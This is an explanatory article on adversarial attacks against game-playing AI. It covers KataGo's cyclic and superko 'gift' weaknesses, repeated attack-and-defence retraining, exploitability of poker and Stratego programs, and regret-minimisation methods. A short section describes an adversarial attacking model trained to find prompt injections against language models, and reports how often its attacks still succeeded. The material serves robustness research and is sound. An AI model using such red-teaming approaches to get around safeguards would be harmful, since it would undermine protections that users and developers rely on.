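Developers can teach a Go program to beat an attack they know about, but no repair tested so far has held once researchers trained an adversary against the repaired program. KataGo learned to beat the original cyclic adversary within months. Training that adversary further brought its win rate back to 47%, and newer adversaries won most of their games against later versions of KataGo. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence didn't make KataGo safe. A program with a different type of network had the same weakness.

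A developer who says a weakness is fixed may mean only that the known attack no longer works, which is easy to check by playing the old adversary against the new version. The developer may also mean that a new attack would be harder to find, or even that no attack that is easy to find remains. An experiment can disprove that last claim but can't prove it.

Tseng and colleagues tested all three claims. They trained new adversaries by victim-play, the method of Wang and colleagues, and compared the compute used to train each adversary with the compute used to train its victim. They measured compute in GPU-days, each equal to one day's work by a V100 graphics chip. An attacker can always match a program by repeating its whole training, which takes 100% of the program's training compute and wins half the games. An adversary that wins most of its games with 10% of that compute has found a much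 more efficient way to beat the program.

### Starting training games from cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players found other kinds of ring online, and Wu added those too. The share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This mostly stopped the known attack. The original adversary had won every game against KataGo playing without search. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, also playing without search, beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%).

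Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary further to attack two later networks. All the adversaries used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on cyclic positions | GPU-days to train or adapt the adversary | Adversary's total compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
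|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

The total for each new adversary includes the training of the earlier adversary it started from. The 10% in the first row is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

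The rising win rates show that the repair hadn't fixed the weakness. They don't show that KataGo was getting worse at defending itself, because each row has a different adversary. Adapting the adversary to the May 2024 network took only 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. Tseng and colleagues stopped while the adversary was still improving, because games against deeper searches had begun to take too much compute.

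Wu had already repaired KataGo a second time by then. In February 2024, he began training it on positions from the adversaries that had beaten the December network. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair. The next adversary won with a larger, longer ring.

The first repair may have left fewer workable attacks. The adversary that beat the December network made almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary varied the shape more. Pelrine studied the new adversary's games, as he had the original's, and tried to copy its attack without a computer's help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network once at 512 visits. But with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

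### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, hoping this would encourage it to explore. The new adversary found a new attack that doesn't involve rings, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although they estimate that this network is superhuman from 64 visits. The adversary's training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

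The attack depends on the *superko* rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays an unnecessary stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. Normally, KataGo could immediately capture one stone in return, but here that would recreate the position from before it played the unnecessary stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary has arranged its other stones so that blocking this capture saves a group it would otherwise have lost.

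KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves they forbid. KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift even without those rules. *Adversarial policies in Go* calls the mistake inexplicable.

Wu suggested an explanation in an online discussion of the results. He wrote that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the one in the gift attack come up fairly often in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. When he changed the superko rule for the adversary's positions, the network's raw predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and did not learn the rare exception.

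He also pointed out that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a search can find it more easily than the danger to a ring. In line with this, the adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine's attack on KataGo worked at one visit per move but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

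The gift attack is therefore a much smaller problem than the cyclic attack. But it shows that a program can improve on one weakness and still have an unrelated one that nobody has noticed. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably there before he began the repairs. The adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits, so testing the two against each other wouldn't have revealed the problem.

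### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo may have needed more practice against attacks, since cyclic positions made up well under 1% of its training games. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share. They trained the June 2022 network against the original adversary, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They repeated this for nine rounds.

In the defence stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. In preliminary tests, larger shares of games against an adversary had often made KataGo much weaker. KataGo's *Extra Networks* gives a more extreme example of narrow training, warning that a network tuned only on 9-by-9 boards will be no good on other sizes.

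In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against its current adversary, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. It rarely reached 100%, although these adversaries were poor Go players. The training made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network, but it was still far stronger than any person.

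The adversary kept finding new kinds of rings. In some rounds it left a large group of its own stones inside KataGo's ring, and in others a very small one. It sometimes let KataGo surround a group in the open and sometimes drew KataGo into its own territory.

The ninth-round adversary had trained against each successive version of KataGo. An outside attacker would have only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. They named one after *atari*, the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move, and the other after its habit of stalling.

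| Adversary | Starting point | Total compute, as a share of the victim's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Eighth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | Early stage of the original adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall | Original adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The victim's compute in this table includes all the attack training from the first eight rounds, which makes the adversaries' shares look slightly smaller.

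The atari adversary scatters stones that KataGo could capture at any time. It surrounds a long ring of KataGo's stones and threatens to cut the ring at one link. KataGo protects the link, but that move fills the ring's last liberty, and KataGo loses the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the loose stones.

The stall adversary passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, this works only because a setting stops KataGo from passing in reply. If KataGo could pass, the game would end and KataGo would win on White's extra points. Tseng and colleagues think that an adversary trained without this setting would probably have found some other cyclic attack.

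Neither of these adversaries could win often at 4,096 visits. The repair could have looked successful from those results alone, but the ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Some earlier versions of KataGo had also looked robust, because the adversaries trained against them in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly at 16 visits or more. The ninth-round adversary later beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on attacks that only partly worked.

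The ninth-round adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, which it had never trained against. The same adversary could therefore beat both versions of KataGo, even though they had trained on different examples of the cyclic attack.

### Does a different type of network help?

To test Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks partly caused the cyclic weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer* instead. A vision transformer divides the board into small squares, here two by two points, and lets each square exchange information directly with all the others, so it doesn't have to follow a ring from point to point. The program learned only from games against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the compute used to train the June 2022 KataGo network.

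The program needed much more search than KataGo to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reached the level of the best professionals at 32,768 visits and was slightly superhuman at 65,536. They also ran a somewhat weaker, faster version on the KGS server, where it reached ninth place. They paid two professionals to play this version, and it won two of the three games.

Tseng and colleagues' program lost the other game after the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger opening. KataGo's developers had added positions from this opening to its training. Tseng and colleagues hadn't included those positions, and their program apparently developed KataGo's old weakness. They asked Li to avoid the opening in his next game, and the program won.

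It was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, compared with 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program, and found this attack the easiest of the new cyclic attacks to carry out.

So the weakness doesn't come only from convolutional networks. The adversary also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained in the same way for comparison, which means the flaw it exploited isn't peculiar to transformers either.

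Both networks learned through self-play, so the experiment doesn't settle whether self-play causes the weakness. It also doesn't show that every transformer would have it. The program's network had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might do better. But they doubt that a few more layers would help, because the program also lost on 13-by-13 boards, where there is less to keep track of.

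The program misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, in a position that researchers constructed. Black was winning, but at 512 visits, the program gave White an average win probability of 79.9%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly. The board was small and the two positions were nearly identical, so the program seems to have trouble with rings themselves rather than with distance across the board.

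More training of the same kind may not help. The transformer became vulnerable early on, and as it got stronger at ordinary Go, it lost more often to the original adversary. The convolutional network used for comparison followed the same pattern but became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so transformers may have a slight advantage. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid of the two network types, which judged a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network did, but still got some wrong.

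### Did new attacks become more expensive?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the repairs made attacks harder, but how much harder depends on how much KataGo searches. After nine rounds of defence, KataGo was no harder to attack at moderate search. The atari adversary won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, which was less training than the original adversary needed to exploit the unrepaired network.

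The repair helped when the AI searched more deeply. The original adversary learned to win against high visit counts soon after it discovered the cyclic attack, but the atari and stall adversaries stopped improving before they reached that level.

They might still have succeeded with more training. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether the atari adversary would have had a similar breakthrough, so they can't estimate how much compute an outside attack would need to beat the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

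The compute needed for an attack also depends on what the attacker already has. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days from scratch, about 65% more than the original adversary, but someone who already had the 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days. A repair may therefore increase the compute a newcomer needs while still leaving an experienced attacker with little to do.

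Repairing KataGo took less compute than attacking it. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend itself took 282 GPU-days, an average of about 31 per repair. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much. But KataGo remains vulnerable if its defense misses even one variation that an attacker could use.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. That would require a more efficient way to produce many different attacks, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Adversaries using a fraction of the victim's compute could still beat every version of KataGo the team tested. Even the adversary that used 5% of its victim's compute, though, would have kept a single V100 chip busy for almost four years, which is a lot of compute for a hobbyist.

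### Why there is always another ring

In the same online discussion, a reader asked whether the new attacks exposed different flaws. Wu replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer were both still cyclic attacks, and that it didn't mean much which variation a particular adversary had found. Once an adversary finds a variation that works, it has little reason to look for others.

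He explained that fights over a ring can vary in many ways, which combine into an enormous number of situations. The ring can be large or small, have a big eye, a small eye or none, and be solid or loosely connected. The stones inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race with an outside group to fill each other's liberties, and there may be a second ring inside the first.

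Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for KataGo to learn to handle them fairly well. Wu thinks too little of this knowledge carries over to rings, which are rare in self-play. This leaves many separate flaws, including some in positions that people find simple. His explanation fits the results of the nine rounds.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that captures the difference between KataGo and a person. A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point in a game, take over some of its decisions and reliably get a much better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't need to foresee the problem.

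None of the repaired programs meets this standard. An amateur could stop the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the gift.

### KataGo since May 2024

Tseng and colleagues presented their paper at the AAAI conference in 2025, but the newest network they tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack those because they would have had to adapt their software first. No later test with a newly trained adversary seems to have been published, so it isn't known how well KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 resist the cyclic attack.

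KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to think this alone will protect it. The KataGo project also warns that one of its extra networks, apparently tuned to beat other superhuman programs, might be fragile in unfamiliar situations.

### A similar test for language models

OpenAI has used a related method to protect language models against *prompt injection*, in which someone tries to make a model follow instructions it shouldn't. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In tests on kinds of attack held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red made new attempts, and fewer than 4% succeeded. This is a harder test than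 replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red can revise an attempt based on the model's response. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they report no attacker trained further against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, this further training exposed weaknesses in the repaired versions of KataGo.

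## Can an AI be trained from the start to leave little to exploit?

In small two-player games, methods that aim at a Nash equilibrium instead of a high win rate can bring exploitability close to zero. In large games, nobody can measure how much weakness remains. Several leading poker programs from 2013 to 2016 aimed at an equilibrium, yet a simple attack won more from them than they would have lost by folding every hand. In the board game Stratego, a program from 2025 beat the most successful human player 15–1, with four draws, although he had three weeks to look for a weakness. A program can win more from weak opponents by adapting to them, but it gives up some of the protection of an equilibrium.

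### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, is the standard method for computing near-equilibrium strategies in poker. It builds on a simpler procedure called *regret matching*. After each round, a player works out how much better each action would have done than what they actually played. This difference is the action's *regret*. The player adds up the regrets *R*(*a*) over all rounds and chooses each action with probability

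$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

An action with a negative total gets no weight. If no total is positive, the player can choose in any way, for example at random.

*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works through three rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the first, the player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The player is therefore twice as likely to choose scissors as paper in the next round.

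| Round | Player | Opponent | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The probabilities reach the equilibrium this quickly only because of the moves in this example. In general they keep swinging, but the average of a player's strategies over all rounds becomes hard to exploit. If a player's average regret is close to zero, no fixed strategy would have done much better against the opponent's average play. When this holds for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, neither can gain much by switching from their average strategy, so the two average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

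### A bluff in three-card poker

A poker player makes several decisions in a hand, and the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. CFR avoids listing these plans by applying regret matching separately at each *information set*, which is a situation as one player sees it, without knowing the opponent's hidden cards.

Kuhn poker, the example in *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019), is small enough to follow by hand. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each pay one chip into the pot and receive one card. The first player can check (pass without betting) or bet one chip. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

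Suppose the first player has the jack. That player can't win if the players compare cards, so a bet is a bluff. At the start of training, both players choose every action with a 50% chance. A bluff wins one chip half the time and loses two the other half, for an average of −0.5 chips. Checking averages −1.25, because the first player loses one chip, or two after calling a later bet. The 50/50 mix averages −0.875, so the regret for betting is −0.5 + 0.875 = 0.375, and the regret for checking is −1.25 + 0.875 = −0.375.

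| Round | Chance of bluffing | Result of bluffing | Result of checking | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | | | | |

By the second round, the opponent has learned to call with a king or a queen, so every bluff loses two chips. The first player has also learned to fold the jack after checking, so checking loses only one. The first player bluffs less in the third round and not at all in the fourth. Once bluffs are rare, calling with the queen loses chips, so the opponent gradually learns to fold it more often, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again.

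CFR also multiplies each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player tried to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". At the first decision, this probability depends only on the deal, so it is always one third and doesn't affect the probabilities in the table.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the equilibrium strategies that the averages approach. The first player bluffs with the jack at most a third of the time and bets with the king three times as often. The second player, holding the queen, calls a third of the time. A bluff then breaks even against the queen and loses two chips against the king. This is an average loss of one chip, the same as checking, so the first player can't gain by bluffing more or less.

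According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) reduces the average regret at an information set at least as fast as 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, and much faster in practice. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes a version that needs less computation per round because it samples one deal at a time.

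### Why strong poker programs were still exploitable

CFR stores a number for every action at every information set, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains. That is possible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which the program Cepheus essentially solved in 2015 using 11 terabytes of storage and over 900 years of processor time. But if players can bet any number of chips, the game has more than 10^160 decision points.

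Developers therefore solved a simplified game. They grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, often the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. During a real game, the program looked up the most similar situation in the simplified one. Its strategy could be close to an equilibrium in the simplified game and still do badly in the full game.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested this with a method called *local best response*. The attacker keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold. After each of the program's actions, the attacker updates these probabilities based on how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then picks the action with the best expected result, assuming nobody bets again.

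To value a bet of *a* chips when it has nothing to call, the attacker calculates

$$U(a) = f \cdot P + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)a\,]$$

where *P* is the pot, *f* the chance that the program folds, and *w* the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 4 chips and the attacker would win half the time by checking, which is worth 2 chips. If it bets 4, the program folds half its hands, and the attacker beats the others 40% of the time. The bet is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4) = 2.4 chips, so the attacker bets.

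Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A player who always folds loses 750 of these units per hand.

| Program | Attacker's winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,675 |
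| Slumbot 2016 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

The three best programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 units of one another. Act1 lost to Slumbot there but was slightly less exploitable in this test. Much of the programs' weakness came from grouping hands into rough categories, while the attacker used its exact cards.

These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, and they depend heavily on how the attacker plays. With the same 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 619 units a hand from Hyperborean 2013 when it could bet from the start, but 5,062 when it only checked or called in the first two betting rounds, because it then had more information about the program's hand before risking many chips.

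An attack can miss a weakness, as happened with another program, which distinguished every hand but allowed few bet sizes. An attacker limited to those bet sizes lost 536 units a hand, although a true best response under the same limit would have won 90. When the attacker could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program was close to an equilibrium in the game it had trained on, but not in the full game.

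A human opponent would find these weaknesses much harder to exploit, because a person sees only how the program plays the hand it has, whereas the attacker could check how it would play every possible hand.

### Regularised self-play in DeepNash

Stratego is an even harder problem. Each player arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights another piece. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

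One direct way to reduce exploitability is to train against the best response at every step. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) proves that this approaches an equilibrium. But nobody can compute a best response in Stratego. For DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues instead changed the rewards in self-play to keep the strategy from cycling (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

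Their method, *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player and penalise the player for moving away from it.
2. Train both players with these changed rewards until their policies settle.
3. Use the new policies as the next reference policies.

If a player picks action *a* and the opponent picks *b*, the player's changed reward is

$$r' = r - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \ln\frac{\mu(b)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

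Here *r* is the normal reward, *π* and *μ* are the two players' current policies, and *η* sets the strength of the penalty. If *η* is 0.2 and a player chooses an action twice as often as the reference policy does, the player loses 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14 points, for taking that action. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

Perolat and colleagues use matching pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match, while the other wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Ordinary learners can circle around the equilibrium forever, because each keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy. With R-NaD and *η* = 0.2, the learners move towards it even if both start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time.

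| Reference policies updated | Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Once | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| Twice | 47% | 39% |
| Three times | 48% | 50% |

The penalty makes training settle, but at first on the wrong policies, because it pulls both players towards a bad reference policy. Updating the reference corrects this. The proof covers an exact version of the method, but DeepNash approximated each step with a neural network, so Perolat and colleagues couldn't guarantee how close it came to an equilibrium in Stratego.

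In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and reached third place in its rankings. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained didn't know that their opponent was a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

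Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, so they had a reason to be critical. Still, the 2023 games show that training DeepNash to aim for an equilibrium hadn't made it safe against top players.

### Do ordinary learning methods do as well?

Researchers developed methods like R-NaD partly because they believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief by calculating exact exploitability in Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have 6 million to 27 million information sets, far more than the small poker games in most earlier tests, but a computer can still find an exact best response in under two minutes.

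The study compared two groups of methods. The first included R-NaD and methods based on fictitious play, PSRO and CFR. The second consisted of three *policy-gradient* methods, which directly make successful actions more likely. One was PPO, which OpenAI had used for OpenAI Five. In 7,000 training runs, none of the methods in the first group outperformed the policy-gradient methods. R-NaD and the method based on fictitious play sometimes came close, but the one based on CFR did badly in every game.

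The policy-gradient methods also guard against cycling by rewarding a policy for staying somewhat random and limiting how much it can change in one update. Rudolph and colleagues used a stronger reward for randomness than is usual for single-player problems. They suggest that PPO may have looked weak in earlier studies because it hadn't been tuned properly.

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of some methods. They stopped each run after 10 million steps, but in early tests that ran longer, exploitability was still falling for all methods, so a longer comparison might have ranked the methods differently. They had predicted that the policy-gradient methods would win, and they warn readers to examine how they tuned the others.

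Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that the simpler approach succeeded in a much larger game. They trained a program for the online strategy game Generals.io with policy-gradient self-play, without human data or a league of past opponents. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had plenty of time to look for a weakness in 256 games, but the program's 74% win rate doesn't measure how well it would do against a best response.

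These results also don't suggest an easy solution for Go. The safeguards help with the cycles that arise when players must stay unpredictable, but perfect play in Go needs no randomness. KataGo's main weakness came from misjudging rings of stones, which more random play wouldn't necessarily correct.

### Stratego in 2025

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, also learned by regularised self-play. Its developers started training with large updates and a strong reward for randomness, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the reward too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

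Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searched before each move. A second network estimated what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program played out possible moves against samples from these estimates. Without a penalty for straying from the trained policy, search lowered the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 1,733, because the program chose moves that worked only against players like itself. With the penalty, search raised the rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

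Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew it wouldn't adapt, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

This is a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because Niemeijer could study a fixed opponent and had a reason to exploit it. His results in Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side, also suggest that he found little to exploit. He lost 26–21, with three draws, to a program without search. He then lost 31–14, with five draws, to a version with search, even though he had already played 50 games against its strategy for arranging pieces. Training Ataraxos for the full game cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

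But neither test used a computer to search for a best response, so Ataraxos could still have a weakness that, like KataGo's, people are unlikely to find by themselves.

### Repairing a strategy overnight

Unlike people, a frozen policy can't change its approach between games. Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, reduced this disadvantage in a January 2017 match against four professionals. The game was two-player Texas hold'em without fixed bet sizes, and Libratus won by a wide margin over 120,000 hands in 20 days.

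Like earlier programs, Libratus had prepared a strategy for a simplified game with a limited number of bet sizes. The professionals tried other sizes to find gaps in it. As Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), the program tracked which unfamiliar bet sizes its opponents used most and how far these were from the sizes it had prepared for. Overnight, it computed near-equilibrium replies to some of them and added the replies to its strategy, so a gap the professionals found one day might be gone the next.

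Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of its strategy to improve overnight. It didn't try to exploit their habits, so they couldn't easily mislead it by pretending to have a weakness. It also calculated new replies during each hand, so it's hard to tell how much the overnight improvements contributed to the win.

### The price of exploiting an opponent

An AI that does try to exploit its opponent takes a risk. Against the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player, always playing paper gains 0.1 points a game on average, but it loses 1 point a game if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. The AI comes out ahead on average only if the opponent uses that all-scissors strategy in fewer than one game in 11.

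A more cautious player could choose paper with probability *x* and otherwise use the even mix. This earns an average of 0.1*x* points a game against the 40/30/30 player and loses at most *x*. If *x* is 20%, the expected gain is 0.02 and the possible loss is 0.2. Lowering *x* reduces the possible loss, but it remains ten times the expected gain.

The player must also be right about the opponent. In 100 games, someone who chooses rock a third of the time will pick it about 33 times on average, but 38 would be quite normal. An opponent can also choose rock often on purpose, wait for the other player to respond with paper, and then switch to scissors.

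AlphaExploitem, by Murgoci and colleagues, learns to adapt to its opponents in small poker games. Its network receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against past versions of itself and a set of weak, hand-coded players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds. The table shows its average winnings in Leduc poker, in big blinds per hand.

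| Strategy | Against weak players from training | Against new weak players |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The record roughly doubled AlphaExploitem's winnings, and the skill carried over to opponents it hadn't faced in training. AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy.

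However, this doesn't show whether AlphaExploitem itself became more exploitable. The experiment by Timbers and colleagues showed that an equilibrium strategy can win far less than a best response would. A proper test would train an adversary against AlphaExploitem over whole sessions, so that the adversary could learn to fake a weakness and then change its play. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well their agent copes with opponents who change strategy.

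### When the game changes

Even a perfect equilibrium strategy protects a player only in the game it was computed for. A small difference can matter a lot, as it did for the poker program that lost heavily to unfamiliar bet sizes. The guarantee also covers only two-player zero-sum games. Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players team up against a third, but it did so without the same guarantee.

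Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that learned which of an agent's legal actions to remove in each situation, such as raising with a particular card. In the largest version of Leduc poker, the agent normally lost 0.09 a hand. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00, or 4.8 times as much, when the attacker chose them.

That agent used ordinary reinforcement learning. Kujur also tested a version of fictitious play that aims at an equilibrium, in a smaller Leduc game. This second agent lost 0.13 a hand with all its actions available, 0.89 when actions were removed at random, and 1.89 when the actions to remove were chosen. The agents kept training after the removal, but their results didn't recover.

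Some of these losses probably come from the reduced game itself rather than from a flaw in the agents, because a player who can't call with a strong hand will lose chips even with perfect play. To measure brittleness separately, a researcher would have to compare each agent with an equilibrium strategy for the reduced game. CFR could compute one, but only by starting again with the new rules.
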